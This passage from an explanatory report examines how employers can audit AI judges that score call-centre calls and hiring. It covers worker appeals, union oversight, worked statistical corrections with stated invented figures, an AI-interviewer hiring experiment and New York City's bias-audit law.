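Employers adopt AI judges partly to avoid spending time listening to calls, but appeals require some of that listening again. At a 1% appeal rate, a team of ten would file 40 appeals a month, which would take 20 hours if each review takes half an hour. That is almost as long as the 25 hours needed to score five calls per worker by hand, as in AWS's example of a company policy. At a 10% appeal rate, the employer would need more than one full-time reviewer for the team. The strongest appeals may also take the longest to review. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, successful appeals involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the others.

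Some people will appeal without good grounds. In a laboratory experiment on school admissions, one admissions procedure never broke the priority rules, so an appeal that alleged a breach could not succeed. Participants still filed at least one appeal in 67% of the rounds in which they were eligible (*School Choice with Appeals* (2026)). Under a procedure that often broke the rules, the figure was 82%. The participants weren't workers and didn't risk upsetting a manager, so a call centre might see far fewer hopeless appeals.

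Strategic appeals can also make scores less fair. Suppose two equally good workers each have 40 calls that the judge correctly failed, and reviewers mistakenly overturn 10% of such verdicts when appealed. If one worker appeals all 40 and the other appeals none, the first gains four passes. Over 400 calls, that raises the worker's pass rate by only one percentage point, but it could decide a bonus for someone just below the threshold.

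Employers can also point to evidence that human exceptions make decisions worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service companies that used job tests. Managers who apparently made more exceptions to the test results hired worse workers on average. This is a good reason not to let managers change scores at will. It is weaker evidence against appeals, because those managers acted on their own preferences, while a worker who appeals can point to a particular line in the transcript.

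An employer could limit each worker to a few unsuccessful appeals a month, with no limit on successful ones. That would discourage workers from appealing every failed call, but would not penalize those whose calls the judge often scores wrongly. Allowing reviewers to lower a score on appeal would also discourage weak appeals, but it would deter workers with good cases too.

### One appeal, many scores

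An appeal is much more useful if the employer treats it as evidence about the rubric. Suppose 120 of the 200 wrong verdicts, including the one on Monica's call about the scam payment, come from a single misreading: the judge marks a problem as unresolved whenever the company can't give a refund. If Monica appeals and the employer changes only her score, 119 of those errors remain. If the employer rewrites the question and re-scores every call about an impossible refund, her one appeal can correct all 120, three times as many as 40 successful individual appeals would.

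Correcting wrong scores requires records that group appeals by question and reason. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking how a company logs the changes that human overseers make, and whether their disagreements with the AI lead to updates. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals, outcomes and the rule changes that follow. An employer could publish a version for its staff with names removed, so that a worker could see that colleagues had already won appeals on the same grounds.

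Appeals give a distorted picture of how well the rubric works, because workers will mostly dispute questions that carry many points. Training or adjusting the judge only to match successful appeals could also make it too lenient, because those appeals contain only failures that became passes. The judge would also need examples of correct failures and mistaken passes.

### Works councils and unions

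Workers can't detect some faults from their own scores alone. A worker with an Indian accent may lose a few points a month to transcription errors and never suspect the cause, but a union or works council that compares the scores of 50 colleagues might notice the pattern. Collecting this evidence is laborious if the employer doesn't provide it. The organisers in *FareShare* had been copying drivers' trip records from screenshots into spreadsheets to calculate lost wages, which was slow and led to mistakes. A works council could instead negotiate for regular figures on scores and appeals, and for the employer to re-score all similar calls when an appeal exposes a fault.

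Pannini and Benassi found that British employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, which left the representatives little room to influence its use in pay or discipline. Italian unions have more leverage because Italian law requires employers to negotiate over new technology tools. In March 2025, the outsourcing company Konecta Italia signed the country's first company-level AI agreement with the communications union SLC-CGIL. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers*, based on interviews with the union's senior representatives, concludes that unions can win real safeguards against surveillance but find it harder to protect workers against job losses and later uses of their data.

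Correcting wrong scores also doesn't stop an employer from using correct ones selectively. An interview about call centres published by McMaster University describes employers who use monitoring records to justify dismissing someone who complained or took a lot of leave. Even top performers make mistakes, so the records can contain evidence against anyone, and arbitrators often don't see that the employer has singled the worker out. If every failed call in the worker's file was scored correctly, appealing the scores won't help her. Her union would need to show that colleagues with similar records kept their jobs.

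## How to audit a judge against what the employer values

Neither appeals nor agreement with human raters can establish whether an AI judge's scores reflect what the employer wants. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that early studies of AI judges relied mainly on such agreement, which is a test of what psychologists call convergent validity. Predictive validity is a separate matter: how well scores predict other facts that depend on the quality being measured. An audit can test both in six steps:

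1. State the goal, and decide in advance which results would lead the company to keep, repair or withdraw the judge.
2. Choose an outcome measure that the judge never sees, such as repeat calls, defects in code or a new hire's later performance.
3. Draw a random sample of scored work, and add extra cases near the thresholds where a score changes a decision.
4. Have people score the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or the outcomes.
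5. Compare both sets of scores with the outcomes.
6. Repeat the audit once the scores affect pay.

If managers disagree about the goal, policy capturing can show how much they disagree. The employer will still need counterfactual tests to look for bias and anchor cases to detect judge drift.

### Planning the audit

Suppose Monica's company has 100 workers who take 40,000 calls a month. (All figures in this example are invented.) Its AI judge scores each call out of 100, and 70 or more is a pass. The judge passes 80% of calls, and the company wants to base each worker's bonus on their pass rate.

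The company's goal is to solve customers' problems as far as its policies allow. Its outcome measure is whether the customer calls again about the same problem within 14 days. The judge reads only the transcript of the original call, so it can't use the later call to reach its verdict. The company also mustn't have adjusted the rubric to predict these repeat calls, because a good match between them and the judge's verdicts would then prove little.

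If verdicts reflect the goal, customers should call back more often after calls marked as fails than after calls marked as passes. The company calls the difference in callback rates the callback gap and calculates it for both the judge and its human evaluators. It will keep the judge for a type of call if the judge's gap is at least three quarters of the evaluators' gap. Otherwise, it will look for a fault it can repair, and will withdraw the judge from those calls if a repaired version also falls short.

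The company picks 400 calls at random and adds 200 that scored between 65 and 75 points, where a small error can change the verdict. Two evaluators listen to each recording separately, and a third settles any disagreement. The company doesn't tell them whether the customer called back, because knowing that could make an ordinary call sound worse. At half an hour per call, the first two evaluators alone need 600 hours in total. Scoring five calls per worker by hand takes the company 250 hours a month, so the audit takes more time than two months of its old quality assurance.

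The extra calls would distort any average that included them, because borderline calls are 15% of all calls but about 43% of the enlarged sample. The company could give each borderline call less weight, but it's simpler to calculate averages from the 400 random calls and use the other 200 only to study borderline verdicts.

| Verdicts on the 400 random calls | Calls | Customers who called back |
| --- | --- | --- |
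| Judge and evaluators both pass | 285 | 34 (12%) |
| Only the evaluators pass | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| Only the judge passes | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Both fail | 70 | 28 (40%) |

### Correcting the pass rate

We assume for now that the evaluators' verdicts are correct. The evaluators passed 300 of the 400 calls. The judge passed 285 of those 300, so its sensitivity (the share of good calls it passes) is 0.95. It failed 70 of the 100 calls the evaluators failed, so its specificity (the share of bad calls it fails) is 0.70.

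These two numbers are enough to correct the judge's overall pass rate. If p is the true pass rate, the judge's passes are made up of good calls that it passes correctly and bad calls that it passes by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 80%, this is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. The judge is too generous overall because it wrongly passes more calls than it wrongly fails. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 1, the judge would pass good and bad calls at the same rate. The formula would then divide by zero, and no correction could recover the true rate.

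Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to test whether a language model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They estimate the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, apply them to a large set of AI verdicts, and widen the margin of error because those estimates are uncertain. They also prove that using the AI verdicts improves on the human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

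The judge in this example isn't quite accurate enough to give a more precise pass rate than the evaluators' labels alone. The corrected rate has a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the evaluators' own pass rate on the 400 calls. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 300 good calls and 100 bad ones. If the company knew both exactly, the margin would be only 0.6 points.

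An employer should also correct the judge's error in the measure it plans to use, whether that is the average score or the acceptance rate. Lyu and Thompson found that one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses an average of only 0.12 points higher than workers did on a nine-point scale. But its scores were bunched near the threshold for acceptable work, so its acceptance rate was 17.3 percentage points higher than the workers'. Correcting its average score would have left most of the error in its acceptance rate.

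### Combining a few human labels with many AI scores

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same data. It starts with the judge's average on all the calls and adds the average difference between human and AI verdicts in the random sample:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all calls + (evaluators' pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the sample)

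The judge passed 80% of all 40,000 calls and 78.75% of the sample, and the evaluators passed 75% of the sample. The estimate is therefore 80 + (75 − 78.75) = 76.25%.

The method works because the judge's verdicts partly show how typical the sample is. The judge passed a slightly smaller share of the calls in the sample than in the whole month, which suggests that the sampled calls were slightly worse than average. The estimate is therefore a little above the evaluators' 75%.

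| Method | Estimated pass rate | Margin of error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's verdicts on all calls, uncorrected | 80% | 0.4 |
| Evaluators' verdicts on 400 calls | 75% | 4.2 |
| Correction formula | 77% | 4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 76% | 3.3 |

The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest margin of error but is probably the furthest from the truth. Its margin accounts only for chance variation in which calls came in that month, not for the judge's errors.

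Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample, but a poor judge only widens the margin of error and doesn't bias the estimate. In this example, the method gives about the same precision as human verdicts on 665 calls, so the company can score 265 fewer. The reduction can be much smaller, and Lyu and Thompson found that the method improved precision only slightly, if at all. They also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

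Feng and colleagues accept a less precise estimate than prediction-powered inference can give because their method also shows what kinds of mistakes the judge makes. An employer can use the same sample to estimate the pass rate with prediction-powered inference and to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which show what needs repair.

### Why one worker's score stays uncertain

Correcting the company's average doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Of the 85 sampled calls that the judge failed, the evaluators passed 15, or 18%. The company can expect a similar share of mistakes among the roughly 8,000 calls the judge fails in a month, but a worker can't tell whether her failed call is one of them.

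Applying the formula to each worker's pass rate doesn't solve this. Because the formula makes the same adjustment for everyone, two workers always stay in the same order, even if the judge put them in the wrong order. It also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every worker. In the sample, the judge did much better on simple enquiries than on disputes:

| | Simple enquiries | Disputes |
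| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls in the sample | 240 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| True pass rate of a worker whose observed rate is 80% | 77% | 85% |

A worker who handles only disputes and one who handles only simple enquiries could both have an observed rate of 80%, but the first would be doing considerably better. Correcting by type of call helps, although the judge may also make different mistakes with different accents or styles of speech. The sample contains only about four calls per worker, far too few to estimate the judge's error rates for any one worker. Even if the company knew those error rates exactly, a corrected rate based on 400 calls would have a margin of about 6 points, so a worker with a corrected rate of 77% might have a true rate above a threshold of 80%.

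A company can use the audit to decide whether the bonus scheme is sound, but a worker who disputes her score still needs someone to listen to her calls.

### Comparing verdicts with what happened next

The calculations so far depend on the evaluators being right, which the repeat calls can help check. Among the 400 random calls, customers called back after 40% of the calls the evaluators failed and 12% of the calls they passed, a gap of 28 points. For the judge, the figures were 35% and 15%, a gap of 21 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages.

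The calls on which the judge and the evaluators disagreed are more informative. When only the judge passed a call, 12 of 30 customers called back, compared with 2 of 15 when only the evaluators passed it. These numbers are too small to rely on, which is one reason for the 200 borderline calls. With those included, the figures are 27 of 66 (41%) and 5 of 37 (14%). The difference of 27 points has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the results had been reversed, the company would have had reason to trust the judge over its evaluators.

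Outcomes also depend on the kind of work people do. In the sample, customers called back after 29% of disputes and 12.5% of simple enquiries. A worker with 300 disputes and 100 simple enquiries should expect about 99 repeat calls a month. If she gets 88, she is doing better than expected, even though her 22% repeat rate is worse than the company's 19% average. The mix of calls can also distort a comparison of verdicts, because a judge that simply failed more disputes would seem to predict repeat calls. The company avoids this by calculating the callback gap within each type of call.

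Luck can also easily move the monthly figure by 4 points either way for a worker with 400 calls and a true repeat rate of 19%. That makes repeat calls a poor basis for one month's bonus, but the luck largely averages out when the company checks the judge on 40,000 calls.

A repeat call is also an imperfect sign that the company missed its goal. The customer who paid a scammer may call again after excellent advice because the money is still gone. Another customer may get bad advice and give up. A second outcome measure, such as closed accounts, would catch some of the customers who gave up. If workers' pay depended on repeat calls, they could game the measure by telling customers to email next time or by recording the second call as a new problem. Engineers can similarly lower their defect count by recording defects as feature requests. An outcome measure is more trustworthy for an audit if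 nobody's pay depends on it.

### After three months of bonuses

The company runs the bonus as a three-month trial that can only add to workers' pay, then repeats the audit with 400 new randomly chosen calls. The judge now passes 86% of all calls. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the corrected rate would be (0.86 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 86%, apparently nine points higher than in the first audit.

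The new sample shows that the old error rates no longer apply. The evaluators pass 304 of the 400 calls. The judge passes 295 of those, a sensitivity of 0.97, but it fails only 48 of the 96 calls the evaluators fail, so its specificity has dropped to 0.50. The corrected rate with these figures is 77%, and prediction-powered inference gives 76%, both the same as before the trial.

The next table compares the two audits. The judge's callback gaps come from all 40,000 calls in the month of each audit and have margins of about 2 points. The evaluators' gaps come from the samples.

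| | Simple enquiries, before the bonus | Simple enquiries, during the trial | Disputes, before the bonus | Disputes, during the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators' pass rate | 83% | 84% | 63% | 64% |
| Judge's pass rate | 85% | 86% | 69% | 86% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Judge's callback gap, in points | 25 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Evaluators' callback gap, in points | 27 | 26 | 23 | 23 |

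On simple enquiries, the judge's gap is over 90% of the evaluators' gap in both audits, above the three-quarters threshold. On disputes, it was about half of the evaluators' gap in the first audit and about a third in the audit during the trial. The evaluators' gap on disputes is uncertain, but combining both samples puts it at 23 points, with a margin of about 10, which is clearly above the judge's 8.

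The evaluators then look at the 42 disputes that only the judge passed during the trial. In 31 of them, the worker had pressed the customer for an "okay", which counts under the rubric as agreement that the problem is solved. The company can fix this fault, so it decides to keep the judge for simple enquiries and repair it for disputes. The new rubric question is whether the worker correctly explained what the company could do, and the prompt now includes the relevant policy.

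In the meantime, the company stops using the judge's dispute scores for bonuses. Workers might neglect disputes if it paid bonuses only for simple enquiries, so it pays a fixed amount for disputes. It then tests the new question on disputes it hasn't used before, since anyone can keep rewording a question until it fits the old ones. If the judge's callback gap on the new disputes is still less than three quarters of the evaluators' gap, the company will stop using the judge for disputes.

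### When only the people hired have outcomes

A call centre can find out what happened after both passed and failed calls, but an employer that hires only the applicants the judge scored highly never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Software teams have a similar problem, because they can't find out whether code that reviewers rejected would have failed in use.

Looking only at the people hired can make a judge seem much less useful than it is. Suppose the judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with later performance if the employer hired every applicant. If the employer hires only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.26, assuming that scores and performance follow a bell-shaped distribution. The judge is no worse, but the scores of those hired are so close together that luck and other qualities explain more of the differences in performance.

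Selection can also bias the result if a recruiter hires low-scoring applicants only when something else about them is impressive. Those hires may do as well as the high scorers, and the judge will then appear to have no value. Even a good result among hires doesn't show whether the judge rejected better applicants.

The best remedy is to decide some cases at random. An employer could hire at random among applicants just above and just below the cutoff, or ignore the judge's scores for a random share of applicants. If it isn't willing to hire people with low scores, it could at least interview some of them without telling the interviewer their scores. That would test the judge against an interviewer's opinion, which is weaker evidence than performance on the job.

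### An experiment with AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment that follows AI-assisted hiring through to employment. It took place in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer service jobs. Between March and June 2025, the experiment randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent used the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters then reviewed and scored every interview, and used it along with a standardized test of language and analytical skills to decide whether to make an offer.

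| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

All three differences are too large to be due to chance. The company's recruiters had not expected this. In a survey, 48% predicted that applicants interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay, and only 13% predicted they would be more likely to stay.

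The figure in the last row could rise simply because a company made more offers, which would leave more of its applicants in work after a month even if the additional people were no better. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60.1% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 56.5% of those interviewed by people. This comparison is less secure, because applicants were randomly assigned to their interviewers, but receiving and accepting an offer was not random.

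AI interviews led to more hires who were still there after a month because more people started work. Of those who started, about 82% in both groups stayed that long. In a newer version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in hired workers' productivity, which is evidence that the company did not get the extra hires by lowering its standards.

People did all the scoring in the experiment, so it doesn't test an AI judge. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also notes that human recruiters kept control of evaluation and hiring. The results suggest that an AI agent can gather useful information for someone else to assess. Its interviews were slightly more likely to be comprehensive (42% against 39%), though about 7% had technical problems and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI.

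Even the human scores are hard to interpret. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, mostly by giving medium scores instead of low ones. These applicants may have given better answers, or the recruiters may have been more lenient because they knew who had conducted each interview. The recruiters also relied less on these applicants' interview scores and more on their language tests. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory role at the recruitment company.

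Researchers could still have an AI judge score the experiment's 34,109 available transcripts and check whether its scores predicted who stayed. This test would face the selection problem, because only 4,160 of the 67,056 eligible applications (about 6%) could be matched to employment records. A stronger test would also randomize whether recruiters follow the judge's scores or their own.

Other research comes closer to testing the scoring itself. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Awuah and colleagues in which adding AI to applicant screening made hiring more successful. Galdin and Silbert's study of proposals on Freelancer.com also compared AI scores with outcomes, though only for workers employers had hired. Those scores lost most or all of their predictive value after ChatGPT's release, so an employer should repeat an audit even if the judge and rubric stay the same.

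### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a much narrower audit. It covers automated tools that employers use to screen job candidates or evaluate employees for promotion, so the law doesn't cover an AI judge that affects only bonuses. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the people it evaluates. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion.

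The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

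This calculation doesn't measure whether the selected people can do the job. A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1 and no validity. A valid tool could have a low ratio if the applicants in one group had less relevant experience. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it necessary to ask whether any screening device measures what the job requires.

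The audits can also miss discrimination, because the law lets auditors combine data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for sales jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but in the combined data the tool selected 80 of 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

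Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found further problems:

- In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios the researchers could check might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.
- Some auditors used test data in place of real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number function. Such an audit reveals nothing about the tool.
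- Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit that the researchers could find. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

The researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

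Enforcement may now become stricter. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that the agency's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was emphasizing enforcement of existing laws on AI. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Penalties under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish selection rates, but they still wouldn't have to find out whether the people their tools select do the job well.
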